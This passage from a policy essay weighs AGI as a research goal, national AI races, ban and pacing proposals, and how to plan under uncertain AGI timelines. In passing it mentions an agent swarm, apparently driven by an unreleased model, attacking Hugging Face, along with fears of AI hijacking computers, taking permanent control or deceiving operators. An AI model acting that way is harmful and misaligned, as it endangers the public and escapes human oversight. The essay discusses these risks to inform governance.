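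That promise depends on a forecast, but the charter does not specify whose. The AI Futures Project's latest dates imply that a leading company could plausibly be within two years of AGI already, while the expert panel's dates imply that the condition is probably decades away. A company that wants to keep competing has an obvious reason to prefer the later forecast.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. A north-star goal is a single aim that guides a whole field. They identify six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

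The first trap is an **illusion of consensus**, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by the work it can do, while the company's reported agreement with Microsoft defined it by profit. An engineer and an investor could both support "building AGI" while hoping for different machines. Open disagreement avoids this trap. Researchers who study fairness in AI now accept that fairness has several incompatible mathematical definitions, so they have to state which one they are using.

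Vague goals can also **supercharge bad science**. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a paper that described a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", though nobody had shown that this ability matches what psychologists mean by the word. AI researchers also often present exploratory findings as if they had set out to test them. A researcher who tries twenty settings and reports the best one has a promising idea, but needs a new experiment to confirm it. It is hard even to say which result would refute the claim that a model is "a step towards AGI".

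**Presuming value-neutrality** means treating a choice about what matters as if it were purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite "universal intelligence", a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance V in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 100 more bits to describe counts about 10³⁰ times less. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than a game of noughts and crosses, so skill at nursing would hardly affect the score. The seemingly neutral formula therefore favours abilities that are useful in simple environments.

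In a **goal lottery**, luck or money determines what a field works on. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while the AI industry invested in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips were already available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the charter's emphasis on economically valuable work shows a similar influence, because a goal can bring in revenue without benefiting science or society.

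Blili-Hamelin and colleagues model the term **generality debt** on "technical debt", programmers' name for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Developers incur generality debt when they build a system that is supposed to do anything and postpone deciding what it is for. The researchers count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from handling many kinds of task to handling many kinds of data. Generality also makes testing harder, because an algorithm meant for "any environment" has no normal operating conditions, whereas engineers can test a lift with the loads it will carry.

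The last trap, **normalised exclusion**, is leaving out people who know about the problem or will have to live with the result. Image-recognition software from large companies labelled Black people as gorillas, and the fault persisted more than eight years after people first reported it. AGI is supposed to affect everyone, but training a leading model costs so much that a few companies largely set its direction. Even top universities have a fraction of those companies' computing power.

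Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field insists on one overarching aim, they suggest that it be to support and benefit people.

### The best replies

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that pursuing AGI makes these problems worse, but they do not compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research. Researchers with narrow aims also chase benchmark scores and overstate their results, so dropping the word "AGI" might change less than the paper suggests.

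A shared target can also coordinate a great deal of work, as Moore's law did for chip companies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement on a goal may be crucial in some cases, such as climate change. But chip companies could measure their progress by counting components, while "AGI" means different things to different people, so it coordinates much less work.

Defenders of AGI as a goal can respond by defining it better, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat as the main alternative to their view. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels for self-driving cars. In their scheme, a "competent" general system matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile. Each level could have its own safety rules. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions may reduce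 some of the traps. They still reject this approach because they think people will project their hopes and fears onto "intelligence" and "generality" however carefully researchers define them.

The record of general systems is a stronger reply. Developers once built separate programs to translate, summarise and answer questions, but one LLM can now do all three. General-purpose models have also done well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. A researcher who refused to work on general systems until somebody specified their uses would have missed much of this progress.

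Specialised systems have had great successes too. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. The success of general models is stronger evidence for training general models than for making AGI the goal. A company can train a general model because that is the best way to get a good translator, without trying to match people at all cognitive work. Even the mathematical proofs of 2026 came from general models working on specific problems.

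The paper's advice therefore fits some institutions better than others. A company can reasonably bet its investors' money on one ambitious aim, but a public research agency has to serve people with many different needs, so it loses more if it funds only one approach and that approach fails. In the AAAI survey of early 2025, 77% of respondents prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI.

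### A Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It described AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating so that suppliers would fill those orders first.

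The proposal drew on a fear that had been shaping US policy for some time. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI turned, in 2021 and 2022, into a worry that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". The US came to support American companies pursuing AGI and to take measures to slow China down, starting with sweeping export controls in October 2022.

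The advantages of making AGI an explicit goal are easier to state if AI accelerates its own development. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and a rival might never catch up. A government project could also protect its models from theft better than a company with thousands of customers. If acceleration is modest or soon meets a bottleneck, however, a three-month lead would be worth little more than three months of progress at the old pace.

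The comparison with the Manhattan Project has two weaknesses. Physicists in the early 1940s had a theory of how a bomb would work and could estimate how much material it would need, while AI researchers disagree about whether they know the remaining steps to AGI. The Manhattan Project also did work that no private firm was going to do. AI companies already spend much more than it cost, even after adjusting for inflation, so public money might mostly pay for work that would happen anyway.

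The Apollo programme, a public, civilian effort, offers another model. In 1961 President Kennedy gave it a goal that anyone could check: to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the decade was over. A government could set a similar goal for AI, such as building a tool that reliably detects when a system is deceiving its operators. AGI would make a poor goal of this kind because people already disagree about whether it has arrived.

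The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, borrows from both. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. This national project to use AI for science could succeed without anyone building AGI.

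### What a race could cost

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that by chasing AGI the United States risks losing the more important race to adopt AI across the economy and the armed forces. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-author Selina Xu made a similar argument that year, saying that Silicon Valley had become fixated on superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI into everyday products.

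AGI and adoption compete for some resources. A chip training the next model cannot serve customers at the same time, and officials planning for superintelligence have less time to fix the rules that stop hospitals from buying software. But the two goals also support each other. Firms hesitate to adopt AI partly because current systems are unreliable, and better models would help fix that. Much of what adoption needs, such as trained staff and well-kept records, uses few of the resources needed to build AGI.

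The argument from adoption is strongest if AGI is far off, because today's tools would then have decades to produce benefits. If AGI is two years away, a lead in using today's tools is worth less, although firms that have already reorganised their work would probably find it easier to adopt AGI too. AI has increased the amount of code programmers write by more than the amount of software they release. This partly supports Horowitz and Kahn, because it suggests that ability is no longer the only constraint.

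A race for AGI could also provoke an attack. Schmidt made this argument in 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reasoned as follows:

1. If one state alone controlled superintelligence, it might be able to disarm or dominate the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone could suffer.
2. Rival states would therefore have a strong motive to stop a project that seemed close to success.
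3. They would have the means to do so. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could ultimately bomb the data centres.
4. Since each side could sabotage the other, none could expect to win a monopoly by rushing.

They called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that supporters of a Manhattan Project for AGI wrongly assume rivals would not try to stop it.

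The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect, because a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to guess how close a rival is to AGI and act before it gets there. If experts inside the same country give dates twenty years apart, a foreign intelligence agency will hardly do better. It might strike a project that posed no near-term threat, or wait until it was too late. Progress that comes from a few clever ideas would also be much harder to detect or bomb than progress that needs a huge new data centre.

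Openly declaring a national race makes the first mistake more likely, because the declaration is evidence that success may be close. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that leaders must not allow a "handover" of society to AI.

### What the United States has done

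US policy treats AI as a race, but its main strategy does not make AGI an explicit goal. The July 2025 AI Action Plan describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance", a line quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The association says the administration originally took a hands-off approach to commercial AI because it believed this would help the country beat China. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) complained that the plan left out both AGI and superintelligence. Most of the plan instructs government bodies, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that it applies mainly to the government, not private firms.

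On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China. He rejected international supervision and compared warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*).

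Trump signed an order making the change a week later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Giella found in early December that some agencies were still using "AI". On 4 December Trump defended the new name but added that the technology "might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it.

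The new name, introduced by executive order, removes a distinction that policymakers need. If "super intelligence" covers spam filters as well as machines far beyond human ability, an official who says the country must win in super intelligence could mean anything from selling more software to building a machine that nobody can control. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this problem the illusion of consensus.

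On the day he signed the order, Trump also brought technology leaders together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room for future laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies taking responsibility for safety.

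### China's different emphasis

China's AI Plus policy, published by its State Council in August 2025, calls for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and it sets no deadline for AGI. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is persuasive partly because of this focus on adoption. If China is competing mainly on adoption, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind in adoption.

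China may still be interested in AGI, since a state can promote adoption while its companies build the most capable models they can. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers and are not far behind in model intelligence, but that a shortage of computing power holds them back. It accuses them of staying close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls, and warns that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, repression and hacking. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit from tighter controls, so it has an interest in describing the threat this way, although its account may still be correct.

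The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI. Before a meeting in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged them to discuss the loss of control over AI models and ways to moderate the speed of development. It did not expect a treaty. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters a great deal if states are prepared to sabotage each other's projects, but it would not slow development.

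### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. When the Center for AI Safety reported on the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right.

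Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

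The first half of the definition would be hard to apply, because a calculator already exceeds human ability at arithmetic. The law would have to say which abilities count and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best one. A machine that met the survey definition of HLMI would surely exceed human cognitive ability, so the bill could ban AGI under some definitions and allow it under others. The second half concerns what a system could do to people, which is closer to the actual worry, but developers may not discover that ability until they have built the system.

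Supporters can reply that laws often begin with a broad phrase and leave a specialist agency to work out the details. They can also point out that a ban is easiest to impose before anyone has what it forbids. Once a company has built a superintelligence worth trillions of dollars, its owners, customers and government will all have reasons to keep it.

The harder objection is that an American ban would not bind China. That would take an international agreement with some way to check compliance, and Trump has rejected international supervision. A ban would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, even a short delay would mean many more deaths. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a substantial chance of killing everyone would still accept the delay, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million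 would not. It also matters when superintelligence would arrive, because a ban on something fifty years away would delay few benefits in the meantime.

### Pacing the frontier

A growing number of people in the industry want to slow down, a position between racing and stopping. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories warned of a real risk that AI's abilities will advance faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

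Companies hesitate to slow down alone because a rival could overtake them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down, and score the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each pair is company A's score:

| | B slows down | B races |
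|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. They both race and score 2 each, although both would have preferred 3. Now suppose that they agree to slow down, that inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and that the penalty is F. Racing stops being the better choice once

d × F > 1.

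If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed two points. Without inspectors, the chance of detection, d, is close to zero and no realistic penalty is enough.

This explains the order of the plan that Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

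Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. The second is that he thinks that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

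In November, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic has also taken steps of its own, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks is nearly half the lead of a company that is three months ahead. It also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This should slow progress by much less than 14 days, because researchers can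 keep working with the previous model.

These measures are small next to the acceleration they respond to. Even if Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks once a year, the doubled pace that METR estimated would fall only to about 1.8 times the old pace (2 × 46/52). ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also noted the contrast between Amodei's appeals and his company's speed.

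Critics disagree about what is wrong with pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. A general slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position, so the proposal would suit Anthropic even if Amodei is sincere. This is a good reason to have governments set the limits, but a weaker reason to reject limits altogether, because rivals who are behind would also gain from the extra safety.

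In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacks the strategy behind the proposal. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safe practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that if even the best current practice is inadequate, spreading it does not justify racing towards superintelligence. Amodei's case depends on careful engineering being enough to make the risks very small, but he gives little argument for this.

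The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws want the companies to go further on their own. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on all the leading laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They think such coordination is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

| Measure | What it does about AGI or superintelligence | Status in early December 2026 |
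|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project proposal (2024) | Makes AGI a national goal | Advice to Congress, with no legal force |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Seeks dominance in AI, without an AGI target | Adopted as policy; mainly binds government bodies |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | Uses AI to speed up science | Set up by executive order |
| AI Plus, China (2025) | Promotes adoption | Adopted as policy; first target date is 2027 |
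| "Super intelligence" order (September 2026) | Renames AI | Signed, but some agencies still say "AI" |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Asks companies to control and audit themselves | Signed by six companies; voluntary |
| Sanders and Casar bill (September 2026) | Bans superintelligence and pauses the most advanced work | Proposed; faced long odds when its sponsors announced it |
| Anthropic's pacing measures (autumn 2026) | Slow one company slightly | Voluntary; evaluators already at work |

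The Sanders and Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it in the new Congress. Lotz expects the balance of power in Congress to shift, and reports growing calls for restrictions on AI.

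## What policies make sense when the date is unknown?

A government can decide how to prepare for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. Measures that are easy to adopt, such as incident reporting, are worth taking even if AGI is unlikely to come soon. More disruptive ones, such as a pause in development, make sense only if the danger is fairly likely or extremely large, so people with different forecasts will keep disagreeing about them. Governments could narrow that disagreement by deciding in advance which evidence would change their plans, but AI companies hold much of that evidence, and some of it may come too late.

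### When preparation is worth its cost

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would reduce the harm if AGI arrived within its planning period, say the next three years. The measure is worth taking if

p × ΔL > C,

where p is the chance that AGI arrives in that period, ΔL is the loss the measure would then avoid, and C is its cost. The lowest chance that justifies the measure is therefore C/ΔL. If ΔL is 20, two measures with different costs compare as follows:

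| Cost of the measure | Worth taking if p is above | Expected gain at p = 20% | Expected gain at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4 − 1 = 3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 8 | 40% | 4 − 8 = −4 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The two forecasts are close to the probabilities that Erdil and Kokotajlo give for AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. People with these forecasts should agree on the cheap measure but disagree about the expensive one. The units are invented, so the thresholds of 5% and 40% do not apply to any real policy.

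Some measures, such as better protection against hackers, would be worthwhile even if AGI never came. Policy researchers call these "no-regrets" measures. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met at the US Capitol to discuss them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants' forecasts varied widely, but that they broadly agreed uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. The policy options that came out of the meeting include independent testing of AI systems, war games, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, co-organised and helped fund the event, so the agreement may partly reflect who was invited.

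### Waiting, and preparing for the wrong future

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait for evidence. Take the measure that costs 8 and the forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance. If she acts now, her expected gain is 2. Suppose instead that in a year she will know whether AGI is coming, and that the measure would by then avoid a loss of 16 instead of 20. She would pay for it only if she needed it, so her expected gain from waiting is

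0.5 × (16 − 8) = 4.

The forecaster at 20% would gain 1.6 by waiting and lose 4 by acting now. Both forecasters should therefore prefer to wait, and both should be willing to pay 1 for a monitoring system that produces the evidence. But if a year's delay reduced the avoided loss to less than 12, the first forecaster would do better to act at once.

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord gives an 80% range for transformative AI of 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is upon us, when governments will have only crude, hurried responses left. He also warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't.

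Preparing for an early date can also do harm if AGI comes late. Call that harm H. The measure is then worth taking if

p × ΔL > C + (1 − p) × H.

The forecaster at 20% should accept the measure that costs 1 if H is at most 3.75, and the forecaster at 50% should accept it if H is at most 18. So they can disagree about even a cheap measure if it would backfire badly.

American export controls on chips could hold China back at the decisive moment if transformative AI arrives soon. But if it arrives in 2035, Ord points out, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. Kannegieter warned in 2024 that leaders who believed AGI was three years away might nationalise laboratories, restrict the role of foreign researchers or ban some large models, all of which could obstruct the work needed to make AI safe.

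A mistake matters more when nobody can undo it. A company that delays releasing an open-weight model can still publish it later, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Some opponents of a pause think that pausing would be irreversible too. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter. That is plausible for a long pause but less convincing for a short one, because companies could go on selling the models they already have. Losing control of a superintelligence might also be irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to pause.

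A pause would also change p itself by delaying AGI. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change the date. A 20% forecast alone gives an official little idea of what any particular action would achieve.

### Which measures depend on the date?

RAND's 2026 report, by Sarma and colleagues, starts from a common argument for planning around an early date. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. A country that prepares early will still have trained experts and working test centres if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050. Defence planners already apply this reasoning to a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for even if they consider it unlikely.

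But Sarma and colleagues also think this argument can understate the harm that preparation does. Rules written too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, weaken defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions never pursued. They recommend prioritising investments that are useful no matter when AGI comes, and stating which other policies assume a particular date.

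They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before a company releases it, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research and infrastructure should continue steadily, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can respond to visible changes in jobs and wages. Applied to five measures now under discussion, the scheme gives roughly this result:

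| Measure | How much its value depends on the date | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Very little, since AI already causes incidents | Now |
| Outside evaluation | Very little | Now, and before each release |
| Security of model weights | Partly: ordinary thieves are a threat at any date, but stopping a foreign intelligence agency costs much more | Basic protection now; the strongest before a model has dangerous abilities |
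| Worker support | Little for the system, a lot for the payments | Build the system now; pay when jobs or wages fall |
| A pause | Heavily | Develop ways to check compliance now; pause if the danger seems close and large enough |

Model weights are the internal values of a trained network, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Protecting them is hard to classify because strong security takes a long time to build. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model to start will have to hold that model without strong security until the work is finished.

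Worker support has the same difficulty, because unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that people keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up. Sarma and colleagues add that if AI automated a wide range of office work at once, retraining might fail anyway, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

Ord wants governments to give more weight to early dates, when the world will be least prepared, but also to keep funding work that takes years to produce results. Founding a research field or training students does little good within three years but can do a great deal within fifteen. In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that people come up with some ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. His example was a disarmament scheme in which a country would saw up its weapons in view of the other side's spy planes.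 Some people who expect AGI fairly soon also favour spreading effort across early and late dates. One of them says in a forum discussion, *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, that large funders should hedge for later dates.

### Choosing the evidence in advance

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessing plans that assume AGI is far off. One is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

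Both triggers may be met soon. The best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and if that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks around March 2027. In August, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. But neither is precise enough to apply automatically. Sarma and colleagues do not specify how often the AI must succeed, and AI has succeeded much less often on companies' own work than on benchmarks.

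A well-chosen trigger can bring people with different forecasts together. Suppose one has a 90% chance of going off if AGI will arrive within the planning period, and a 20% chance of going off if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the two forecasters should then revise their estimates as follows:

| | Forecaster who starts at 20% | Forecaster who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger goes off | 53% | 82% |
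| The trigger does not go off | 3% | 11% |

The expensive measure was worth taking above 40%. The forecasters disagreed about it at the start, but they should both support it if the trigger goes off and oppose it if it doesn't.

Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. People argue about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues prefer to track several indicators and reassess often, since annual reviews would be too slow if progress is fast. However, officials can easily ignore a reassessment that commits them to nothing. A law could instead require the government to publish a decision within, say, 60 days of a trigger, without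 dictating what it decides.

People who expect slow change also want early warnings. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's plans to turn their system for testing AI agents into one that shows when agents cross thresholds for large real-world effects. The two were also working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, and they consider common ground on policy more important than agreement about the future.

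### Resilience or restricted access?

The two sides disagree much more about limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this with licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models, an approach that Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute instead recommends resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Many of their proposals would help in any future, including early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. They also favour open models and competition between regulators, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

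Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act now, although a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, takes their essay to mean that laws against existential risks would now address the wrong problems. They object to restrictions that would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, makes the case against restrictions. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the basic techniques of AI are widely known and other states can match the leading models within months. Restrictions would therefore delay others by a few months at most, and governments would have to keep tightening them as AI became cheaper to build. A country that relied on them would be in trouble as soon as somebody leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train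 one.

Restrictions also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software, a technology that later made online banking possible, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software.

Computer security is their main example of resilience. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing repairs. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Governments could guard against biological attacks by checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would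 also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was painful and that, for a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they think the US government has done far too little about that risk.

Resilience may also come too late if progress is sudden. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can improve itself. Cars changed the world, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Suppose a country needs two years to replace the old software in its hospitals. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold before the work is finished. Resilience also works only if society survives the shock, so it would not help against an AI that took control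 permanently.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent such a loss of control, but they write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". That is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone. Restricted access and resilience can also support each other, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A three-month delay is useful if hospitals spend it repairing the flaws that a new model can find, but if nobody uses the time, the restriction only postpones the attack.

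### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

If ΔL is large enough, p × ΔL exceeds C however small p is. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a current example. Gowers, a mathematician, agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be

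0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million.

This calculation is useful only when there is reason to believe that a measure lowers the risk, and a rough idea of by how much. For a reduction of one in a million, it gives 8,000 lives saved, which would seem to justify almost any small project. But nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a million or raises it by as much, for example by helping developers build more capable AI.

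Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations altogether. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but there is no such record or exact model for AI catastrophes. Estimates of the risk differ by factors of ten or more, and restrictions might even increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

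Their criticism is a good reason to distrust precise calculations. But a government still has to judge the odds, because refusing an expensive measure also implies that the danger is too unlikely to justify it. The disputed odds are also not tiny. Henry (2026) notes in *Whatever the Odds* that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics think the survey's wording encouraged alarm.

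Henry also quotes Paul Christiano, who told an audience in Toronto in November that people need to prepare whether the probability is 5%, 50% or 90%. That is right for cheap measures, but whether an expensive one is worth taking can depend on whether the probability is 5% or 90%.

### Hidden and late evidence

Policy triggers fail if nobody outside the companies sees the evidence. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) calls companies' internal and often secret AI development a serious threat to society. Later events support this view. A model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's acceleration.

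Secrecy can prevent the agreement that a trigger would otherwise produce. If it halves the chance that the trigger goes off when AGI is near, from 90% to 45%, the two forecasters disagree whether or not the trigger goes off. If it does, the one who started at 20% rises only to 36% and still opposes the expensive measure. If it doesn't, the one who started at 50% falls only to 41% and still supports it.

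Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to use a standard measure of how much of their research AI is doing. They expect companies to be reluctant to share the results unless others do, because rivals might benefit and regulators might react, so they suggest joint commitments or a government-run arrangement. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would help too, but a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. A legal duty to report the figures confidentially to a government agency would be more dependable and would not require companies to reveal their methods to competitors.

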